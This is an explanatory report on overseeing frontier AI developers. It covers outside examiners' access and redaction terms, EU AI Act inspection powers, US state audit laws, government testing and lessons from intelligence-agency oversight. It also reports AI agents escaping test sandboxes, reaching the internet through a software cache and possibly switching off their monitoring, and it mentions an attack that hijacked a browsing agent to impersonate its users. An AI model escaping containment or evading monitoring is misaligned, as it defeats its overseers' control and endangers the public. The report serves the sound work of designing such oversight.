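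Anthropic relies more on an information barrier within METR. The six embedded researchers have signed binding agreements, and METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six researchers' work. The barrier limits the damage one careless person could do. But it keeps METR from combining what it learns from different projects, which matters because a weakness at one company may well exist at another.

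An agreement could let the examiner share a general description of a failure, such as "agents could reach the internet through a software cache", after the company has fixed it and checked the wording. It could also bar embedded staff from joining a competitor for a year. An escort is reasonable in a server room, but the examiner should be able to interview employees without one.

### Payment and choice of examiner

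An examiner that depends on the developer's fees may soften its findings to win the next contract. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its risk assessments. Donations fund its work, and it reported commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026. It does accept free access to developers' models, which it needs for its evaluations and research, and a developer can still decline to invite it back.

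Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work could make training safer, but a board shouldn't count it as an independent examination.

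Anthropic says examiners must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Applied strictly, these requirements could exclude most commercial firms. A large consultancy such as Accenture may hope to sell a developer other services, so the board should ask for a list of all business between the two companies and set a limit on it.

Even an examiner with no financial ties to the company that chose it owes that company its position. Experts cited by Reuters raised this objection about both Anthropic and OpenAI. In many of its agreements, OpenAI also approves each member of the examiner's team. A developer needs some say over who is on the team, because it can't give access to someone it suspects of theft. But its objections to individuals could be limited to stated security grounds, with the safety committee deciding any dispute.

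The committee should also choose the examiner, for a fixed term of two or three years, and managers should not be able to end the engagement early. The committee would still be part of the company being examined, but its members have less to lose from a bad report than the executives who ran the project. The examiner also has some bargaining power, because few organisations can do this work and a public resignation by a respected one would embarrass the developer.

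### Publication and redaction

A developer with a veto over publication can block an examiner's entire report. A redaction right lets the developer remove only parts of the report, but it can be nearly as powerful if it covers everything the examiner learned inside the company. The agreements so far differ widely on both rights.

| Agreement | What the examiner can see | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|
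| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data, the private risk report and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk teams see, with three exclusions | No veto; Anthropic can redact only narrow categories, and METR can dispute this publicly |
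| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the examiners could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |
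| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests, safety documents and staff | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's October and November reviews did not come from its new embedded arrangement with Anthropic. The October review appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced that arrangement, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had engaged them earlier and that they did not have the new level of access. They based the review solely on the internal risk report. Anthropic did not use its veto or its redaction right, and METR changed no conclusion in response to the company's comments.

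The two reports of 5 November also came from older work. One was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and the other assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Anthropic had far more access to give this time, and it kept the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The October review and the November reports therefore don't show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction right.

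Anthropic has allowed criticism under the older terms. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR objected, for instance, that a survey of how staff used the model was too small and poorly framed. Anthropic still invited METR back for a much larger study, which suggests that it wanted more than praise.

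An examiner can also judge whether a company was justified in withholding information from a public report. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. The February 2026 report had no redactions, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not assess whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate. An agreement should ask for an opinion on both redactions and unpublished evidence, because a company can hide as much by omitting information as by redacting it.

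At a minimum, the examiner should be free to publish a sentence on whether the redactions affected its conclusions, which lets readers judge how much the gaps matter without revealing any secrets. METR did this after a pilot in February and March 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

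Apollo's November agreement lets it explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is better than the terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI, which gave METR and Redwood no equivalent right. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, but could not tell readers on their own authority what the company had removed from the public summary. They said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

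### What the November redactions cost

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. It also judged that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

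Anthropic let METR publish all of these conclusions while the company was preparing to list on the stock market. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful in reaching them. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

The redactions also changed the balance of the published evidence. The report includes the results of informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and an individual's speed is not the same as the whole company's. Someone who reads only the published evidence could therefore give the polls far more weight than METR did.

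METR's forecast has a similar problem. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. But it said that its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in the conclusion. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of these obstacles. Other experts could have helped most with this analysis, since it was where METR was least sure of its answer.

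McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This argument is serious because a published method can't be recalled, and a competitor might use it with weaker safeguards.

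Anthropic gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason for the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which reason applies to a particular one. If Anthropic had labelled each redaction as a trade secret or a hazardous finding, readers could have seen how much it removed for its own benefit.

Publishing evidence is worth some commercial cost because it lets outsiders check the conclusions drawn from it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its formal review, METR more cautiously called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold, and agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anyone can compare the report with the policy and dispute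 Cotra's reading, but outsiders cannot examine the redacted evidence in the same way.

The case for wider scrutiny is stronger because experts had previously misjudged the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic could get a second opinion on the redacted evidence without publishing it by showing it to another examiner, who would publish only whether it agreed with METR and how confident it was. Anthropic could also set a date, perhaps a year later, for reconsidering each commercial redaction, since many training secrets lose their value as competitors catch up. The safety committee should settle disputes over redactions within a fixed period, such as ten days. Otherwise managers could use a dispute to delay an unwelcome report until after the launch it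 concerns.

### Who receives the full report

OpenAI received a 61-page report from the METR and Redwood pilot, while the public got a broad summary. Security can justify withholding the full report from the public, but a report addressed only to "the company" might reach only the team that built the system.

The agreement should require the examiner to send the report directly to the safety committee on the same day that managers receive it. The committee should get the draft as well as the final version. Companies usually check drafts for factual errors, and directors can compare the two versions to see whether managers also persuaded the examiner to drop a conclusion. Limits on what the public may read shouldn't apply to the committee's copy, except where the law restricts what a particular director may see.

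The examiner also needs to meet the committee without managers present and to be able to call its chair during the engagement. If a researcher discovers in the second week that agents can switch off their monitoring, waiting until the twelfth week to report it would be too late.

A full report is most useful if someone then checks the fixes. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A return visit of a few days would have let them repeat their attacks. The board should include a return visit in the original agreement, because managers who have declared a problem solved have little reason to arrange one afterwards.

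### Levels of assurance

Directors who receive a favourable report need to know how thorough the examination was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, leads a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

AAL-1, the lowest level, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, with limited access. Higher levels require deeper access and rely less on what the developer tells the auditor. AAL-4 means continuous verification that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor, and could support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

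Transluce's six-week check of material that OpenAI has approved in advance looks much like AAL-1. METR's embedded team at Anthropic goes further, but it is still far from AAL-4 because Anthropic decides what counts as an excluded category. Apollo couldn't reach AAL-4 either while OpenAI picks the people it interviews, since a deceptive company would pick the ones who knew least. A board should have the examiner state in its report which level it reached, so that nobody later cites a six-week check as proof that a model is safe.

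### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get bigger teams with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would copy it. Both can be right, because six people with good access are a large improvement on none even if they are too few for an audit.

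After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for others, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. If each of the six METR researchers read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year, they would get through 720,000 a year, or about 0.15% of the 481 million.

Random sampling wouldn't solve the problem. If the team read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found nothing wrong, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all transcripts contained a serious incident. But with 481 million transcripts, that could still leave nearly 481,000 containing one. Anthropic's search found four incidents, and a random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss all of them.

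A small team can do more by testing how the company searches. The examiners could secretly add 100 realistic records of escaped agents and count how many the company's scan finds. They would also need to compare the list of scanned records with a full inventory of the company's tests, because Anthropic's July scan missed a whole set of transcripts. Two people could do both checks in a few weeks, while the other four interview staff and follow up on what they hear.

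Krell suggests judging Anthropic by whether it adds embedded examiners as its models become more capable. An agreement could specify the increases in advance, for example two more examiners whenever the company reports that a model has crossed a new risk threshold. Anthropic would then have to provide more desks and laptops, and METR would have to find more qualified examiners.

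## Inspection by governments

Outside examiners work inside a frontier developer with the company's permission, which it can decline to renew. A government can require access by law, although most official testing of AI models still happens by agreement.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to AI models since its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, it depended on developers to offer access. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, but no EU authority had, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

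### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, and the Commission publishes the relevant articles on its AI Act Service Desk.

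Officials would normally start with Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which lets them demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to draw up, and any other information they need to judge whether the developer complies. They may talk to the company before sending a request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. Lawyers can answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for any mistakes in their answers.

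If the developer's answers are not enough, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model directly, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may question the developer about its tests and safeguards before it asks for access to the model.

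The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which allow more access than METR's agreement with Anthropic. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that employees have. The regulation has no list of exclusions like the one that excludes customer data and model architecture from METR's access, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

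The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, where this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them. But security staff use the same kind of logs to detect theft, so turning them off while outsiders can reach the model weights is risky. A safety committee could propose that someone independent of the engineers keep the logs sealed until the evaluation ends.

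The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out inspections on its behalf. Before appointing them, it must consider any ownership, management or staff they share with a developer, and their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint METR or Apollo, which know these companies best. The developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides. By contrast, OpenAI approves each member of the examiner's team under many of its private agreements.

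These articles do not let officials search a developer's offices without warning, which the Commission can do in competition cases. Evaluators who don't know that a log exists would still depend on the company to mention it.

### Secrets and fines

A developer can't refuse a request just because the answer contains a trade secret, but Article 78 protects the secret after the company hands it over. Everyone who applies the Act must respect confidentiality, and Recital 167, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to trade secrets, national security interests and classified information. Under Article 78, officials may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts accept the same duties, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them.

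How well this works depends on the Commission's own security. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect access to a dangerous model, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics.

If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it can make a company justify every claim of confidentiality, document by document, and describe each redaction. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company a chance to object. Such a rule would have made Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report much easier to judge.

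The company can defend itself, but its directors may not see all the evidence. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted file, which might include papers from a competitor or a hacked organisation. Directors would have to rely on those advisers, much as directors without security clearance rely on a subcommittee that has it.

Classified information and legal advice could both complicate EU inspections of American developers. A developer can't give EU regulators a finding that the US government has classified. Its legal advice may also have less protection than its lawyers expect. In competition cases, EU courts protect only advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe. If the courts apply the same rule to AI regulation, regulators could obtain a memo from an American company's in-house lawyers.

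Under *Article 101*, a company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could pay up to €900 million. The 7% maximum given in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* is for other violations, such as banned uses of AI.

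A rich company might pay €900 million to protect a design it values more highly, so the Commission's power over sales also matters. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the European market before formal proceedings begin if it has preliminary evidence of a violation and sees a risk of serious damage. Neither text mentions stopping a training run. The danger could therefore arise before the Commission's clearest power applies, as it could for a safety committee that can only veto releases.

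### What Brussels has used since August

The Commission sent its first formal requests at the end of August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked leading developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

The European Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates its first approach to October. On 6 November the Commission asked for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and which incidents happened in Europe (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,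 it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In July, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public heard. By November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, was complaining that she lacked complete information and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a company can promptly report the incidents it has found and still not know about others. Virkkunen said that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

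A request for documents can't solve that problem, because the company can only hand over what it has already noticed. An evaluation with access to the test records might solve it, but there is no public sign that the Commission has begun one. In December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with its plans expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg adds that the case could increase tensions with the United States, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

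It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, which is why Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls them a test of the law. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

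On that reading, the Commission can investigate an escape but can't inspect the sandbox beforehand. Bloomberg's sources mention a second argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would let officials investigate earlier, though a court may struggle to reconcile it with the exemption. The exemption should matter less when the model under test is already on sale in Europe, because the developer then has continuing duties for it.

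Several European civil society groups want the Commission to use its other powers too, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs staff who can verify those claims.

### State laws in the United States

American state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, and only Illinois requires an audit. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version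 for five years.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. These documents are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, with the details aggregated and the names removed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state requires independent audits. No outsider therefore has to see the unredacted version of what a developer publishes.

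Illinois SB 315, enacted in the summer of 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the company follows the law and test its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also requires developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). An Illinois audit could therefore show whether a developer keeps its own safety promises, which none of OpenAI's four new examiners will check.

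The auditor must be able to read all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again the next year.

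The public will get a redacted audit report with a description of each redaction and the reason for it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The developer only has to keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. This requirement makes it harder to destroy evidence before a lawsuit, but officials who suspect a problem may need a subpoena to see the full report. Illinois also requires that directors receive quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports. The board should itself require the auditor, like any other outside examiner, to send the full report directly to the safety committee.

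According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 address AI auditing, but neither, as introduced, would force a frontier developer to accept an audit. In its original form, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification would bring some protection against lawsuits over injuries, which would give developers a reason to volunteer, but they could also look for the least demanding certifier. AB 1405 would make auditors who carry out legally required AI audits enrol with a state agency, and would restrict them from taking jobs with companies they had just audited.

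### Testing by agreement

The US government's main body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no power to require developers to give it access to their models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, also tests models by agreement.

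These tests have revealed serious flaws. In 2025 CAISI found a way to take control of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web for users, and to impersonate those users on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Companies may show more to testers who can't fine them, and can do so earlier. Under the Commission official's reading of the AI Act, the Commission has to wait until a model reaches the market or escapes, while the British and American institutes can test it months before release. But the company can limit the testing time, withhold a model or end the arrangement. Neither institute can delay a launch, and the British one says it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

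The two institutes also publish their results inconsistently. In late 2024 they published joint reports on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Earlier that year the British institute had published results for five models without naming them, so readers learned that the safeguards were easy to defeat but not which developers had made the models. Withholding attack methods protects the public, but anonymity mainly protects the developers, who may require it as a condition of access.

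The announcement of the 2024 American agreements said that the companies would receive feedback on possible safety improvements, but didn't say that the feedback would reach their directors. A board can make its directors' access to the feedback a condition of the company's cooperation, without a change in the law.

Testers need classified knowledge to tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. It also drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level Anthropic's engineers could work with, and the engineers used the list to build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones.

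A board could ask the agency for an approved summary of how well the filter works. The summary would omit the model's answers that worried the agency's testers. If the agency refuses, only directors with clearances can judge whether managers are acting on the finding. The public would have to trust both the agency and the company, and an agency that wants to use the model has an incentive to be easily satisfied.

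### Inquiries after an incident

After something goes wrong, officials can often demand evidence that no testing agreement covers. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony, and can ask a federal court to enforce its demands. It generally keeps this material confidential and can't publish trade secrets.

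The FTC is a consumer-protection agency, so it is better placed to investigate whether a company misled its customers than whether a model is safe. But its settlements can change how a board works. Its settlement with Facebook, for example, required an independent privacy committee on the board.

Congress has fewer limits on what it can publish. Its committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the Constitution protects members who reveal a company's secrets in official proceedings. Committees also claim that they can override attorney-client privilege, although the Supreme Court suggested in 2020 that witnesses keep it. A company does not have to answer a letter from a single senator. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats have since won both chambers, so new committee chairs will decide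 in January whom to subpoena.

An Australian parliamentary inquiry gave the public a detailed account of the Medicare breach through documents tabled in parliament. Some were officials' own emails, which OpenAI had no contractual right to redact. But an Australian committee has little practical power to make an executive in San Francisco testify, so testimony like Jason Kwon's depends partly on the company wanting to stay on good terms with Australia.

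Many authorities are asking about the same events, so a company may give them different answers. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged far more incidents to investigators than it had disclosed publicly, and the European Commission has also asked for a count. The safety committee should receive every official demand and every reply. Its staff could then check the numbers against each other and against what managers told the directors, before a regulator does.

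The powers of each body in December 2026 were roughly as follows.

| Who | Enter | See | Order a halt | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No surprise searches under these articles, but it can require access to internal systems | Documents, source code, weights and whatever employees can see | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU; no stated power over training | Findings without business secrets, unless there is an overriding interest in disclosure |
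| California and New York (New York from January 2027) | No | Published frameworks and incident reports; California also gets summaries of internal risks | No; the state can seek penalties | Annual reports |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | On terms agreed with the developer | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | No | A redacted report |
| CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute | By invitation | What the developer grants | No | Some results, usually without hazardous details |
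| Federal Trade Commission | Not on its own authority | Documents and testimony it demands | Through a court order or a settlement | Findings, but not trade secrets |
| Committees of Congress | No | Documents and testimony under subpoena | No; Congress would have to pass a law | Almost anything they obtain |
| Australian parliamentary committees | No | Official papers and testimony, with little power over people abroad | No | Almost anything they obtain |

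## What oversight of intelligence agencies shows

American legislators have had permanent committees to supervise intelligence agencies since the 1970s, and British legislators have had one since 1994. Like a company's safety committee, these committees judge work they can't discuss with the people they act for. Some of their failures later became public in great detail, so a board can learn from them.

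### How Congress supervises the agencies

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the President to keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The President must do this without being asked, but an activity can begin without the committees' approval. Agency heads must also inform the committees, though the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* qualifies this duty with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. An agency can cite that phrase to justify leaving something out.

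The rules are stricter for covert action, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The President must normally sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The committees usually receive it before the operation starts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), they must also be told of any significant change to the finding and of any failure. A signed finding makes it hard for a president to deny having approved an operation, and legislators can compare it with what the agency did.

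Since 1980, the President has been able to limit advance notice of an especially sensitive covert action to eight legislators, known as the Gang of Eight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, they are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The committees have staff with security clearances who read documents and question officials, but a briefing for the eight alone can exclude most or all of those staff.

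In 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that intercepted communications without court orders. He sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter about it, which Cheney did not answer. In the letter, Rockefeller said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate or endorse the programme without staff or counsel to consult.

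The letter appears in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee*, a memo by Rockefeller's current and former staff (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014). The staff also cite a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general. According to that report, the agency's director continued the programme in March 2004 partly because the legislators he had briefed the day before supported it. When the press revealed the programme in 2005, the administration argued that Congress had fully supported it. Officials could cite the restricted briefings as evidence of consent, even though the legislators had no means of checking what they were told.

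Agencies also have inspectors general, who audit and investigate them from inside. The President appoints the CIA's inspector general with the Senate's consent, and only the President, not the CIA's director, can dismiss that person.

A 1998 law lets intelligence employees report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and the agency head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine because Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't meet the law's definition of an urgent concern. The inspector general, who had found the complaint both credible and urgent, told the committees that it existed, and they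 received it about two weeks later. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

### Britain's committee and its judges

The United Kingdom's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them, Parliament appoints them, and they elect their own chair. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists the seven organisations the ISC oversees: MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the intelligence and security parts of the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office. Members routinely see highly classified material and set their own agenda, according to Civil Service World's *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office*.

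Electing the chair has protected the committee's independence at least once. In 2020 the members chose Julian Lewis over the candidate Boris Johnson's government preferred. The government expelled Lewis from its parliamentary party for several months, but he remained chair until Parliament dissolved in 2024, according to the Institute for Government.

The committee has less control over its own office, because its staff and resources are controlled by the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) objected that an overseer should not "sit within, and be beholden to, an organisation which it oversees". In April 2026 the Cabinet Office minister told Parliament that his department had agreed to the increase in budget and resources that the committee wanted (Jarvis, 2026). The increase should ease the shortage, but the Cabinet Office could still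 refuse the committee's next request.

The prime minister can also delay the committee's reports, because the prime minister must first consider whether publishing any part of them would harm the agencies' work. By convention, the committee asks for an answer within ten days. A report on Russian interference in British politics, due in March 2019, did not appear until after the general election that December. The Institute for Government said the delay seemed to be about the committee's conclusions rather than protecting secrets.

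The ISC can't stop an operation, but Britain's judicial commissioners, who are serving or former senior judges, can block some surveillance before it starts. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant for the most intrusive methods, such as intercepting someone's messages, normally takes effect only after a commissioner approves it. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusion that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. In an urgent case the warrant can take effect first, but a commissioner must decide within three working days whether to approve it, and the surveillance must stop if the commissioner refuses.

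A safety committee could copy this emergency exception, since work that starts without approval stops unless someone independent confirms it. But advance approval works only if officials ask for it. The United States has had a special court for foreign-intelligence surveillance since 1978, but the NSA programme that troubled Rockefeller began without an order from it.

### Who knew about the CIA's interrogations

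After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret detention. It used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on 39 of them, including sleep deprivation and waterboarding (simulated drowning). Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in her foreword to its *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) that the CIA had tortured detainees by any common meaning of the word. She added that the covert-action authority President Bush approved in September 2001 did not provide for coercive interrogation. Legislators who read that authority would therefore have had no warning that the CIA would use these techniques.

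Adler and colleagues reconstruct who learned what, partly from the CIA's own records. As members of Rockefeller's staff, they were not neutral.

| Date | Event | Who in Congress knew |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | The Justice Department approves the techniques, and the CIA starts using them | Nobody on the Senate committee |
| September 2002 | The CIA briefs the two leaders of each intelligence committee | Four members and a few staff |
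| June 2004 | The Senate committee's leaders receive a report on the programme by the CIA's inspector general | In the Senate, the chairman, the vice chairman and their staff directors, who may not share it with other members |
| September 2006 | The CIA briefs the full Senate committee hours before President Bush announces the programme | All members of the committee |

The first briefings did little to restrain the CIA. At the House briefing, someone questioned whether the techniques were legal, and the CIA deleted this from its record of the meeting. Bob Graham, the Senate committee's chairman, asked several times for more information. CIA staff knew he would leave the committee in January 2003, and they put off further briefings until he had gone, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014).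 An internal email discussed how to get "off the hook on the cheap".

Secrecy rules also kept some committee members from seeing documents that others had received. Senator Carl Levin had repeatedly requested a Justice Department opinion on the techniques, and he asked about it at a hearing in July 2005. He didn't know that the committee's chairman and vice chairman had received it a year earlier, attached to the inspector general's report. The conditions on that report barred them from sharing it, and the other members could not read the opinion until spring 2007.

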